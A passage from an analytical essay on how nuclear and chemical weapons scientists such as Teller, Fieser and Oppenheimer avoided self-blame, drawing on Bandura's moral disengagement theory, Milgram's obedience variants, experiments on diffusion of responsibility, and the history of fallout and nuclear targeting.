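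Teller's guilt did give him a reason not to protest, though. If protest could not save anybody's soul, there was less point in it, even if it might have saved people in Japan. He also thought, for other reasons, that no agreement could outlaw a decisive weapon, and he may have been right. He blamed himself and kept working, which is unexpected under Bandura's theory, in which anticipated self-blame restrains people.

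Teller also sent a copy of the letter to Oppenheimer, his director, with a handwritten note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, at least on the main points. Teller may therefore have chosen some of the letter's words with Oppenheimer in mind.

In his memoirs, more than fifty years later, Teller still stood by his letter's attack on secrecy but now denied that helping the "ghost" out of its bottle had been terrible. Wellerstein quotes him as writing, "That was our job as scientists", and this became clearer to Teller when he learned how much progress the Soviet Union had made on a nuclear explosive.

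Teller's 1945 letter does not mention a rival. He brought the Soviet Union into his account later, when his guilt had gone. We would expect this order if a rival threat had given him an excuse, but also if he had learned something important about the world and changed his mind. Wellerstein adds that Teller sometimes claimed in later life to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, which the letter contradicts, so his memory of his own views is unreliable.

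Teller was partly self-critical in his memoirs. He conceded that Szilard had been right, because the scientists who produced the bomb "bore a special responsibility". He thought Oppenheimer had also been right that they knew too little about politics to have a valid opinion. He wrote that they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to President Truman.

### Fieser and the rifle maker

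Louis Fieser, the Harvard chemist who led the development of napalm in 1942, similarly distinguished between developing a munition and using it. In 1967, when protesters against the Vietnam War had made napalm notorious, he told reporters that nobody could blame the manufacturer of the rifle that killed President Kennedy, and that he would do the work again to defend the country.

The comparison with a rifle maker who doesn't know his buyer works quite well for Vietnam, because Fieser could hardly have predicted in 1942 which war his government would be fighting 25 years later. It works badly for the Second World War, because he was working for one customer, the American government, and its targets were clear. In 1943 the army tested napalm bombs on replicas of German and Japanese houses, and in March 1945 American bombers used napalm against Tokyo, killing about 100,000 people. A rifle maker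 who had built a weapon to order for such a customer would have more to explain.

Fieser also said that inventing napalm didn't qualify him to judge its morality. He was right that chemistry had given him no special moral insight, but he was no less qualified than anyone else. Like Teller, he concluded from his lack of special authority that he need not have a view.

### Subdivided jobs and shared decisions

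Displacement holds someone else answerable, whereas diffusion can leave a person feeling that nobody is. Bandura describes three ways diffusion happens: dividing a harmful enterprise into jobs that each look harmless, making decisions as a group, and acting as a group, so that each member can attribute most of the harm to the others. For example, a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the execution chair said he "never pulled the trigger" and so wasn't the executioner. Bandura also argues that once a job becomes routine, people focus on doing it efficiently and stop asking whether it is right.

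Weapons projects work in all three ways. Four physicists advised the government on using the bomb in June 1945 as a panel, and Oppenheimer signed the report on its behalf, so everyone involved could truthfully say that the decision wasn't his alone.

Bandura tested the effect of shared responsibility with Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson in 1975. They asked participants to supervise a group of people solving problems, and to punish poor performance with electric shocks on ten occasions. Some supervisors set the strength of the shocks individually, while others set it jointly. The supervisors didn't know that the shocks never reached anybody.

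Supervisors punished more severely when they shared the responsibility. The researchers also varied how they described the people receiving the shocks, and supervisors were harshest when they shared responsibility for punishing people described in dehumanizing terms. Unlike in most such experiments, the researchers recorded how the supervisors judged their own actions. Supervisors who excused the punishments behaved more harshly than those who disapproved of them. Those who were personally responsible for punishing people described in human terms rarely made excuses.

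This experiment is some of the best evidence that diffusion and self-excusing thoughts occur together. It doesn't show that the thoughts caused the harshness, because the supervisors may have punished first and justified it afterwards. A supervisor who sets a shock jointly with others also has less influence over it, so he may take less care without deceiving himself. The supervisors were also strangers brought together for an afternoon, whereas members of a weapons laboratory know each other for years and have time to notice what their separate jobs produce together.

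In 2005, Bandura, Michael Osofsky and Philip Zimbardo compared staff who carried out executions at penitentiaries in three Southern states with staff who gave emotional support to the condemned prisoner and the victims' families, and with guards who took no part. The executioners scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications, on disavowing personal responsibility and on dehumanization. The support teams rejected these excuses most strongly, and the uninvolved guards also rejected them, but less firmly.

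These results fit Bandura's theory, since the people who did the killing had the most self-blame to avoid. But prisons may choose execution teams from staff who already find executions easy to justify, or those staff may volunteer, and a comparison made at one time can't rule this out. The same selection problem applies to weapons laboratories. The study also shows that dividing the work doesn't spread the excuses evenly. The support teams helped the execution run smoothly but made the fewest excuses, perhaps because comforting people gave them little to excuse. A safety engineer at a weapons laboratory might feel much the same.

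### Compartmentalization

A secret programme can make diffusion of responsibility a rule by limiting each worker's knowledge to what his or her own task requires. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called this compartmentalization the heart of security in his 1962 memoir. At Oak Ridge, young women watched dials and adjusted knobs on the machines that separated uranium. Most of them learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima.

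Workers in an ordinary factory can ask what a part is for, but in a secret programme asking breaks the rules, so someone who would rather not know can avoid finding out by obeying them. Colleagues can't combine what they know either. The work may therefore look harmless to each person doing it, although the managers know what it is for.

Compartmentalization explains less about the best-known scientists, because senior people usually have wider access. Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss the whole project at regular colloquia, and Teller knew what he was working on. The operators at Oak Ridge could claim ignorance much more credibly than almost any physicist who has written a memoir.

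South Africa's Project Coast shows how the rule can separate a programme's stated purpose from its uses. The project began in the early 1980s, when South African troops were fighting in Angola against forces with Cuban and Soviet support. The military feared that those forces had chemical weapons, so it could present the research as protection for its soldiers. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran the project through front companies. One of them, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories near Pretoria, did the biological work.

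Schalk van Rensburg, who had run laboratory services at Roodeplaat, testified to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission in June 1998. He said the most frequent instruction was to find a way to kill an individual that would look like a natural death. A list of items the laboratory had handed over in 1989 included poisoned chocolates and cigarettes containing anthrax, neither of which would have protected a soldier in Angola.

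Under a need-to-know rule, the person who grows a bacterium needn't learn who will put it into a cigarette, and the person who hands over the cigarette needn't learn who will smoke it. Each can truthfully say that he poisoned nobody, but he can know that there will be a victim without knowing the victim's name. If van Rensburg was right about the instructions, at least some of the scientists knew what kind of use their work would have. He blamed his superiors, as one would expect from a witness at those hearings. He also admitted that he had known, which was against his interest and so makes his testimony more believable.

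The threat from Angola therefore gave the scientists at Roodeplaat a respectable reason for the programme, and it also justified the secrecy that kept them from checking whether that reason applied to their own tasks. Employees may also accept secrecy more readily, and put questions aside more easily, if they believe an enemy is listening.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

A scientist who knows exactly what he is building can still make the replacement excuse, the claim that his refusal would change nothing because someone else would do the work. Economists have tested this excuse in laboratory experiments involving real money and harm.

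In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a mouse be gassed. When people decided individually, 45.9% accepted. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports that 75.9% were willing when buyers and sellers bargained in a market in which each trade killed a mouse. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main difference, but their further treatments indicated that it arose because people in the market decided repeatedly and the others only once. The experiment is also a weak test of the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Each participant could make only one trade, so, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, at least one person in every trading pair could have prevented a death by refusing.

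Falk, Neuber and Szech designed a better test in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019; journal version 2020). In the baseline condition, 124 people each decided the fate of one mouse, and 46.0% took €10 and let it die. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without communicating. Each could take €10, but if even one member did, all eight of the group's mice died. In this condition, 58.6% took the money. Every group had at least one member who took it, so all the mice died, compared with fewer than half in the baseline.

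The researchers explain the difference with a model. Let the value of €10 be 1, and let *c* be how much the death of the mice bothers a participant, measured on the same scale. Let *p* be the chance that all seven others refuse, which is the only case in which his choice matters. If he takes the money, he ends up with 1 − *c*. If he refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − *p*, so he can expect −(1 − *p*)*c*. He does better by taking the money whenever *c* is less than 1/*p*.

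Someone who decides alone has a *p* of 1, so he takes the money only if the mouse's death bothers him no more than losing €10 would. Someone who puts *p* at one in four will take it even if the deaths bother him as much as losing €40 would. He cares no less about the mice, but he thinks refusing the money is less likely to save them.

The participants' answers fitted this model. Those who thought their own choice was less likely to matter took the money more often. In a second experiment, people could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. The gap was wider, with 39.7% keeping the money when they decided alone and 58.3% in groups of eight. When the groups repeated the choice, after learning that somebody had already destroyed their donation, the share rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Repetition made almost no difference to people who decided alone.

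In a third version, the eight members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, and 72.1% made the selfish choice. Once one person had destroyed the donation, nearly everyone who chose later took the money too, and only two of the 30 groups saved the donation. A scientist who joins a weapons programme after the first successful test is in a similar position to these later members.

The participants may just have been right that someone else would do it, so this is not necessarily all moral disengagement. Their refusal usually would have changed nothing, and they didn't exaggerate their powerlessness. On average, people in the charity experiment overestimated the chance that their choice would matter. Observers who took no part in the choice, and whom the researchers paid for accurate guesses, gave similar estimates. At least in this experiment, then, people did not make up the belief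 that "someone else will do it" to suit themselves.

Ziegler and colleagues come closer to Bandura's process. In their experiment, trades between participants cancelled donations to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market, any trader could supply everybody, so nobody could stop a trade by staying out of it. There, 83% tried to make trades that earned them tiny gains and did comparatively large harm. In two markets where individual traders had more power to prevent trades, only 16% and 32% did. Yet people in the different markets rated such trading as about equally inappropriate, so those in the first market still held the norm but broke it far more often. The researchers measured what people thought was socially appropriate, but not whether they blamed themselves.

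Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments on whether people use the replacement excuse to justify selfish acts. Their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm of moral conduct limits the excuse's effect on behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the traders who ignored a norm they accepted. Perhaps a norm restrains people only while they expect others to follow it, and the traders could see that others didn't.

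A survey experiment with 2,414 Germans offers some support for this. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked people to choose between cheaper products and more expensive ones with lower carbon emissions, with real payments for some of the choices. Two of the groups got the same facts, but one also read an excuse such as "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". In the preliminary results, people who read the excuse made more selfish choices, especially about transport and clothing, and thought such choices were more common and more acceptable. The excuse may therefore weaken the norm against selfish choices.

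This suggests that a rule against weapons work will do little to restrain scientists who believe that everyone else is breaking it. The 1972 treaty banned biological weapons about as clearly as international law can, and the Soviet programme grew after it.

Weapons work differs from the experiments because a good physicist may be hard to replace, whereas anyone can press a button. A colleague who took over his job might work more slowly or miss the idea that made the design work. "Someone else will do it" may then only mean that someone else will do it later, and a year's delay can matter a great deal in a war or a negotiation.

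Some people claim that whoever replaced them would be worse. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then the British foreign secretary, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would supply the weapons with fewer scruples. The Los Alamos engineer who told Rosenthal that somebody had to do the work properly reasoned similarly. This may be true of a safety engineer, whose successor might be careless. It is less convincing from someone who specializes in making the bomb more powerful, because a less skilled successor would make a less dangerous weapon.

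A rival adds a second possible replacement, the scientist on the other side. "If we don't build it, they will" compares outcomes, because it matters who ends up with the weapon, although it sounds like the excuse that a colleague would do the work anyway. A scientist can use either argument, but strengthening one weakens the other. If a colleague would do the work just as well, his staying does nothing to keep his country ahead of its rival. If his country does need him, refusing would slow the weapon down, so he can't say it would change nothing.

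### What lack of control excuses

The best objection to this argument is that scientists often do not control how a government uses their weapons, and should not. It would be bad for a democracy if physicists could decide which wars it fought. On this view, Teller and Fieser were being properly modest, and it is unfair to treat a true statement about who makes decisions as a psychological defence.

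The objection is right that signing would have given Teller no control. As far as historians know, Szilard's petition never reached Truman, so Teller's signature would have achieved nothing. But a physicist who signs a petition is only voicing an opinion, and no more usurps the government's authority than a citizen who writes to a newspaper about a war.

A person can also be responsible for his part in something he couldn't have prevented. Falk and colleagues discuss the firing squad, in which several people shoot at once so that no single shot decides whether the prisoner dies. Sometimes one gun contains a blank, so that each member can hope his shot was harmless. It is more sensible to hold every member responsible for the death, together with the people who gave the order, than to conclude that nobody in the squad is responsible because no single member made a difference.

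Some people accept that someone else would have done the work if they had refused, but don't think this excuses them. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who hid Enron's losses, said that the energy company would have found someone else, "but that doesn't excuse it". Falk and colleagues found a few such people among their participants. Of those who were certain that their choice couldn't save the mice, 17.9% still turned down the money.

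Others will think this pointless, since the mice died regardless. Someone who judges acts only by their results can reasonably treat his own powerlessness as a reason, but he should then take small chances seriously too. A scientist with one chance in a thousand of changing a decision that would kill 100,000 people would, on average, save 100 lives by trying. "I probably can't stop it" is therefore a much weaker reason than "I certainly can't", though people easily shift from one to the other.

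Ignorance is a better excuse than powerlessness, if it is real. The operators at Oak Ridge had no reasonable way of discovering that they were helping to destroy a city, and it would be harsh to blame them for Hiroshima. Someone who suspects the purpose and is glad of a rule against asking is in a different position, because he has chosen not to know. How people act once they find out is also informative. Anyone who stayed at Oak Ridge after 6 August 1945 knew what the plant was for.

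Scientists may also have more control over the options a government considers than over the choice it makes. In 1945 the officials who would decide about the bomb could not judge for themselves whether a demonstration was practical. They depended on the advisory panel, which could propose none that was likely to end the war. Yet Wellerstein says the project put no technical effort into finding a way to use the bomb without bloodshed, although scientists had urged the idea. The officials could hold the experts responsible for the lack of an alternative, while the experts could say that the decision belonged to the officials. Nobody had the job of designing a demonstration, though Teller thought half a century later that the scientists should have offered one to Truman.

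## Distorting consequences: harm kept out of view

A scientist who accepts his share of responsibility for a weapon may still not face the harm it could do. He can avoid asking about the harm, treat it as small, dispute the evidence for it, or assume that it will never happen. Bandura discusses the first three. The fourth hardly arises in his cases, but it is very common among nuclear weapons scientists.

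### Milgram and the closeness of the victim

Bandura claims that distance makes harm easier, and he cites four versions of Milgram's experiment as support. The experimenter gave the same orders in each version, but Milgram moved the "learner", an actor, closer to the volunteers who believed they were shocking him. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts of obedient volunteers against Milgram's handwritten records.

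| Where the learner was | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| In another room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| In another room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Beside the volunteer, who held his hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, volunteers were told to give electric shocks to a "learner", and obedience fell by more than half as he was brought closer to them. Hearing his cries from another room made almost no difference, but far more volunteers refused once he was in the room with them. If this holds outside the laboratory, even extensive reading about victims might do little to restrain a weapons scientist.

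Forty people per version is a small sample, so Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 versions together, with 740 volunteers. After they allowed for other differences, volunteers closer to the learner still obeyed less. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes a later re-analysis with the same result. In one little-known version, the learner was a friend or relative of the volunteer, and only 3 of 20 volunteers obeyed to the end.

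Many volunteers also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, which would have been easier with the learner behind a wall. Some of the difference may therefore come from what people believed and not from how much they sympathized. That would still matter here, since disbelief in the harm is one form of distorting consequences, although these volunteers were right that the shocks were fake.

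Weapons designers are much further from any victim than Milgram's volunteers were. During atmospheric testing, they at least felt the heat and the shock wave. By the 1980s the tests were underground, and Gusterson told Caldicott that designers in the control room saw only needles flickering on oscilloscopes. Some of them liked to visit the craters afterwards.

Bandura thinks a picture can make distant harm harder to ignore. He suggests that the photograph of a Vietnamese girl burned by napalm probably did more to turn Americans against the war than countless written reports. But the photograph was taken in 1972, and Gallup had already found by 1968 that most Americans thought the war was a mistake.

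### Not asking

Frank Terpil, the arms dealer who supplied Idi Amin, didn't want to know what his customers did with the goods. "You have to blank it off," he said, because if he thought about the consequences all the time, he wouldn't be in the business.

Terpil described moral disengagement unusually clearly. He expected that thinking about the victims would stop him, so he deliberately didn't think about them. He could do this only because he already had a fair idea that his customers tortured people.

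A dealer is an imperfect model for a scientist, though. Terpil sold finished goods and could stay ignorant of their effects, but a bomb designer spends his days calculating how powerful an explosion will be. He can still avoid learning which city it might destroy and what would happen to the people there. A separate group, the specialists in weapons effects, studies the damage. Terpil could also have found out by asking what Idi Amin did with torture equipment, whereas a Livermore designer who asked whom his warhead would kill could learn only what might happen in a war.

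Their motives differ too. Terpil called himself "neutral, and commercial" and claimed no cause except some help to British and American covert operations. Most weapons scientists work for one government, usually their own, and believe they are defending it. A scientist with such a cause has less need to avoid the facts, because he can admit that the weapon is terrible and say the enemy makes it necessary. The Project Coast scientists who prepared poisons without learning whom they were for had more in common with Terpil.

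An organization can also make it awkward to ask how many people its weapons would kill. *Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) describes a military briefing on the American nuclear war plan. In such briefings an officer goes quickly through many slides showing what percentage of each type of target the weapons would destroy. When someone in the audience asked, "How many people do you kill?", the officer answered that they were discussing "counter-military operations" and continued, although military targets can be in the middle of large cities. He may only have been following the rules of a briefing, but people who learn that the question is out of place will stop asking it, whether or not they have uneasy consciences.

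### Minimizing the fallout

Bandura (1990), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in Terrorism*, cites experiments in which people readily recalled the benefits they had learned of a harmful act but had more trouble remembering its bad effects. He adds that people are especially likely to minimize harm when they act alone and can't easily escape responsibility. By that reasoning, the staff of a large laboratory may have less need to minimize harm than a lone inventor.

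A speaker can minimize harm without saying anything false by choosing which true figure to give. In his 1962 book *100 Million Lives*, Richard Fryklund argued that a more accurate nuclear arsenal could save many lives in a war. Eden points out that he could have called the same book *Half the Population Dead*.

Official statements about fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear tests, often used averages to keep harm out of view. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini that was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout landed on the inhabited island of Rongelap and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Many islanders vomited, and some later lost hair and developed burns. At the end of the month Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the islanders had seemed to him "well and happy". He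 suggested that a chemical in the coral, rather than radioactivity, had caused the fishermen's skin injuries. Most of the Rongelap children who were under ten at the time later developed thyroid abnormalities.

In February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission disclosed that the Bikini test had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. It also reassured Americans that all the tests so far had given them, on average, about as much radiation as one chest X-ray, and said the country had to weigh the risk against the importance of testing to its security. The Soviet Union was also testing hydrogen bombs, which gave officials a reason to accept the risk and a motive to make it sound small.

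Edward Teller and the RAND physicist Albert Latter made a similar argument in their 1958 book *Our Nuclear Future*. They compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight, or of smoking one cigarette every two months. The comparison was plausible for the average person, but it left out how many people ran the risk. If the tests gave everyone an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying of cancer, no individual would have much reason to worry, but about 29,000 of the world's 2.9 billion people would die.

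Citing the average dose also obscured the much higher doses some people received. Radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests fell on pastures and reached children through fresh milk. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that it would cause about 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer in the United States, with a plausible range from 11,000 to 212,000. Most people survive thyroid cancer, but this is a very large harm to leave out.

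Teller and Latter may not have been making excuses, because nobody could measure the effect of such small doses directly, and estimates still depend on extrapolating from larger ones. It would help to know whether they treated other small risks the same way. A physicist who dismisses a one-in-100,000 risk from fallout, but thinks a remote chance of Soviet cheating is a decisive reason to keep testing, is applying two standards. He could defend this if the cheating would be catastrophic enough, but then he should also multiply the fallout risk by the number of people exposed to it.

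### Disputing the evidence

Bandura's example of disputing the evidence is the tobacco industry, which for years denied that nicotine was addictive and that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. The testing programme had a smaller dispute over more than 4,000 sheep that died in the spring of 1953 after grazing near the Nevada test site. Some of the veterinarians who first examined them suspected radiation, but the Atomic Energy Commission attributed the deaths mainly to malnutrition. The ranchers sued and lost in 1956. In 1982 the same judge decided that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned that ruling.

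The commission had a motive to blame the pasture, because it needed local goodwill to keep testing in Nevada. Its scientists may still have been sincere, since malnourished sheep do die and scientists ought to question claims about causes. But it is suspicious when someone demands near-certainty that fallout killed a sheep and settles for much weaker evidence that the next test will make his country safer. That double standard makes it very hard for any harm to count against testing.

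### Weapons that nobody will ever use

A designer who believes that nobody will ever use his weapon can accept an estimate that it would kill 10 million people and still think his work will kill nobody. He doesn't need to avoid, shrink or dispute the casualty figures.

This belief usually depends on a rival, since deterrence requires an adversary. The rival also changes which victims the designer considers. Once he has ruled out the deaths his own warhead might cause, he has only to consider the people the enemy would kill if the designer's country lacked the warhead. This helps explain why the Livermore scientist who objected to conventional weapons felt more comfortable with nuclear ones.

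The belief that the weapons will never be used may be quite reasonable as a forecast for the next year. But a warhead can last for decades, so the belief also has to hold for governments that don't exist yet. Gusterson told Caldicott that weapons professionals tended to think as if the current international situation would stay the same indefinitely.

The belief also leaves out people whom nuclear weapons harmed without a war. In 1990 Congress set up a compensation scheme for uranium miners and people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests. A designer who said in 1985 that his weapons had never hurt anyone would have overlooked these people, even if deterrence had worked perfectly.

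A scientist can believe in deterrence and still keep the victims in view. He could say that he thinks war is very unlikely, but that if he is wrong, his warhead may kill a million people.

### Morrison and Serber in Japan

A few of the bomb's makers did see its effects. In September 1945 a small Manhattan Project team went to Japan to examine Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It included Philip Morrison and Robert Serber, Los Alamos physicists who had gone to the Pacific island of Tinian to help prepare the bombs, and William Penney, a British mathematician who had watched the Nagasaki explosion from an aircraft.

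Morrison came back determined to make other people understand what he had seen. He described the casualties to a Senate committee that December. In *One World or None*, a 1946 collection by scientists, he imagined a single bomb exploding over Manhattan and described New Yorkers with the injuries he had seen in Japan. He thought Americans would find the destruction of Hiroshima abstract because they didn't know its streets. He left Los Alamos in 1946 and argued for arms control for most of his life.

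Serber spent much of the trip taking measurements, including of the shadows the flash had left on walls, which showed how high the bomb had exploded. In his 1998 memoirs, he recalled a horse grazing happily although the flash had burned the hair off one side of its body. When he told the story at Los Alamos, Oppenheimer scolded him for making the bomb sound benevolent. Serber said much less in public than Morrison about the morality of the bomb, and he never campaigned as Morrison did. The horse story is weak evidence about his conscience, since people often recount odd details from terrible places.

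Penney went home and led the project that gave Britain its own atomic bomb in 1952.

These different outcomes don't contradict Milgram's results. His volunteers could still stop the pain they were causing, whereas the team arrived about a month after the bombings, when the war was over. Morrison had been politically active on the left before the war, so Hiroshima may have given him evidence for his campaign more than it changed his mind. Penney could have concluded from the same ruins that Britain must be able to deter such an attack. A scientist who fears a rival can therefore see a weapon's consequences firsthand and take them as a reason to build another.

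### How planners left out fire

Penney studied objects such as crushed petrol cans to estimate the strength of the blast. American investigators were also most interested in the blast. A specialist who spent decades studying nuclear blast recalled in a letter to Physics Today that the people who wrote the official bombing survey were sometimes annoyed by fire damage because it made the blast damage harder to assess.

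For decades, American war planners calculated the damage from a nuclear weapon's blast and left out the damage from fire. Yet a nuclear explosion over a city can start a mass fire that destroys well beyond the area the blast does. In an example from Lynn Eden, summarized by the National Security Archive, a bomb at the Pentagon would burn almost everything within an area of 40 to 65 square miles.

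Eden, in *Whole World on Fire*, traces the omission of fire damage to the US Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. Officers who wanted to destroy particular buildings needed to know how much blast would knock them down, so they recruited experts on blast and paid for research on it. Their predictions of blast damage became very good. Fire, which received much less study, seemed unpredictable, so planners left it out of their calculations. Eden calls this way of seeing the problem the "blast frame". Planners nearly added fire in the early 1990s but decided against it.

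In a hostile review of Eden's book, also titled *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) objects that no reliable calculations of mass fire existed before the 1980s. He also says that blast destroyed a much larger area of Hiroshima than fire did, a claim the letter to Physics Today disputes. He accuses Eden of alleging a conspiracy, but her explanation doesn't need one, and his own, secrecy and official inertia, is fairly close to hers. If he is right about the calculations, the early planners had a good reason to leave fire out, but that would not explain the decision in the 1990s.

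Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, suggested that planners may have found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would find it repugnant. Eden had considered both possibilities and found little sign of either, since the planners showed no particular sensitivity about fire and did not expect the public to see their calculations. She concedes that research on senior Air Force officers might find more moral concern.

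The planners' incentives also make a guilty conscience an unlikely explanation for leaving fire damage out of the estimates. Their job was to make sure targets were destroyed, and counting fire would have made each weapon look more effective. According to *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004), leaving it out allowed them to demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. The estimates greatly understated the harm, but apparently not because anyone was trying to avoid self-blame, so this isn't moral disengagement. A scientist who relied on the official figures could honestly underestimate what his weapons would do.

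### Lifton's psychic numbing

Lifton, the psychiatrist who interpreted the designers' certainty as a sign of denial, also argued more broadly that people live with such weapons by becoming numb. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, and many told him that they had seen the dead and dying but had quickly stopped feeling anything. He called this "psychic numbing" in *Death in Life* (1968). In later books he argued that people who plan for nuclear war or design the weapons also become numb, though they have not lived through a nuclear attack.

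Bandura argues that self-blame stays inactive because a person ignores, minimizes or disbelieves the harm, so making the harm plain should help to revive it. Lifton, by contrast, argues that a designer may know the casualty figures by heart and feel nothing, in which case more figures won't help. Hahn's shame when he saw Russian soldiers dying from his gas fits Bandura's account better, but Milgram's volunteers who kept going while they could hear the cries are harder for Bandura to explain.

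Bandura also insists that acting on a moral imperative is "a conscious offense mechanism not an unconscious defense mechanism". He was writing about terrorists who justify their violence, but the description also fits a weapons designer who argues openly for deterrence. Both accounts could be true of the same designer, who might consciously defend his work and still be numb to what it could do.

Numbing is hard to disprove because calm behaviour counts as evidence for it. Eden found no horror among the planners, but Lifton could answer that numb people wouldn't show any. Gusterson may have become numb when his bad dreams about the bomb stopped, or he may just have got used to it. A researcher could try to tell the two apart by asking calm designers to talk at length with bomb survivors. The conversation should shake designers who had got used to the bomb, while numb ones should show little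 emotion or find a reason to leave.

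## Blaming and dehumanizing the rival, and the measured effect of threat

A scientist who has thought hard about the people his weapon would kill can still avoid blaming himself. He might think that their side brought it on them, which is attribution of blame, or that they aren't fully human, which is dehumanization. The two mechanisms are somewhat inconsistent, because blaming the enemy for starting a war assumes that the enemy had the distinctly human ability to choose otherwise.

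People combine blaming a rival with dehumanizing it. Two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman answered a church leader who had objected to the atomic bombs. He mentioned Pearl Harbor and the murder of American prisoners, then wrote that when dealing with "a beast you have to treat him as a beast".

### "They forced us" and "circumstances forced us"

Attribution of blame includes feeling provoked by an opponent and feeling that the situation left one no choice. A driver who hits a cyclist may say that the cyclist swerved or that the road was icy.

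The physicist Harold Agnew blamed the opponent. He helped to measure the Hiroshima explosion from an accompanying aircraft and later directed Los Alamos. In 2005 he told the BBC that he had felt at the time, and still felt, that the Japanese "deserved it". He complained that people forget what came before, such as Pearl Harbor and the massacre at Nanking. Most of those who died in Hiroshima had no part in either. Agnew argued that there are "no innocent civilians in war" because everyone contributes to the war effort, but this can't be true of small children.

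Anyone who blames a rival for a nuclear weapon has the same difficulty, because most of the people the weapon would kill did not make the threat. Still, Agnew may not have been making an excuse, since he had no self-blame to avoid if he never thought the bombing was wrong.

Three other physicists put the blame on Japan more indirectly. In August 1945 Luis Alvarez, Philip Morrison and Robert Serber wrote a letter from Tinian to Ryokichi Sagane, a Japanese physicist they had known in the United States. An American aircrew dropped copies over Nagasaki with the measuring instruments. The three told Sagane that, as scientists, they deplored "the use to which a beautiful discovery has been put", but that many more bombs would follow unless Japan surrendered at once. This made Japan's leaders answerable for the next bomb. The letter was also a practical attempt to end the war, and a warning has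 to include the consequences of ignoring it.

Haber blamed the enemy before the harm took place, when he told Hahn that the French had used gas first, while Agnew gave his reason sixty years afterwards. Haber's claim is more likely to have influenced what someone did, because he used it to recruit Hahn, who had objected.

Oppenheimer blamed circumstances. In his November 1945 speech to the Los Alamos scientists, he listed several motives for building the bomb, including the fear that the enemy would get it first, which he said had worn off a little once the war was clearly won. But he said the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity". "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing," he told them. This is false of individuals, since Rotblat had stopped. Oppenheimer may have meant that scientists as a group will always pursue such a discovery, which is more plausible but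 doesn't show that any one of them had to. His argument also doesn't depend on having an enemy, so it would have applied equally well after Germany's defeat.

A scientist can also blame the arms race, in which each country builds because the other does. There is some truth in this, because a country may be worse off if it abstains while its rival builds. But if the race forced his country to build, it forced the rival too, so he can't consistently blame the rival. In practice, people often switch between the two claims.

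Almost anyone can claim to have been provoked. McAlister notes in *Russian war fever* that Osama bin Laden presented his followers' attacks on the United States as a defence of threatened Palestinians and of children dying under the sanctions against Iraq. Soviet biologists who believed in a hidden American weapons programme could likewise say that the Americans had left them no choice. Both honest and dishonest people make this claim, so a listener has to check who did what and when.

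### People described as animals

In the main experiment on dehumanization, a 1975 study, supervisors thought they were punishing poor work with electric shocks. Some heard the workers described in human terms, some heard them described as animal-like, and others heard no description. Supervisors gave stronger shocks to the workers described as animal-like than to those described in human terms.

The researchers also varied whether punishment seemed to work. For some supervisors, the group's performance improved after each shock. Bandura reports that even these supervisors could not bring themselves to be harsh with people described in human terms. Other supervisors sharply increased the shocks to people described as animal-like, even though the shocks usually led to worse performance. Bandura thinks they took the failure to improve as further proof that the group was at fault.

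If he is right, contempt for people can lead to blaming them. He also describes the reverse, in which observers who hold victims partly responsible for their own suffering come to look down on them. Similarly, in an arms race, a government that threatens a despised rival and then sees it build more weapons may conclude that the rival is incorrigible when it is frightened. The experiment doesn't test this, and a government that reacts to a rival's new weapons usually has better reasons for its reaction than the supervisors had for theirs.

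The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of dehumanization. Calling people animal-like insults them, so the supervisors may have punished the workers harshly because they thought unpleasant people deserved it. A better test would compare people described as vicious but fully human with people described as harmless but less than human. In a doctoral thesis on dehumanization and killing, Webber (2014) similarly argues that it is uncertain whether dehumanizing people causes others to harm them, because earlier studies had weaknesses.

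### How much dehumanization the testimony contains

The available testimony from nuclear weapons scientists contains very little dehumanization. On the flight back from Hiroshima, five days before Truman's letter about the beast, Alvarez wrote to his four-year-old son that he regretted having taken part in "killing and maiming thousands of Japanese civilians" that morning. He hoped the bomb would prevent further wars, which is a moral justification, but he described the victims plainly and as people. Even Agnew, who was much harsher, referred to the dead as civilians and said they were guilty, but did not call them animals.

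The Cold War interviews are similar. Gusterson's Livermore scientists came closest to dehumanization when they described some governments as too irrational to have nuclear weapons. They were mainly judging governments, and a person can think a dictator reckless without thinking less of the people he rules. Denying that a whole people can reason would be different, and some psychologists would count it as a mild form of dehumanization. The Los Alamos engineer whom Rosenthal interviewed came a little closer to dehumanization, because she assumed that her Russian and Chinese counterparts lacked her Christian ethics.

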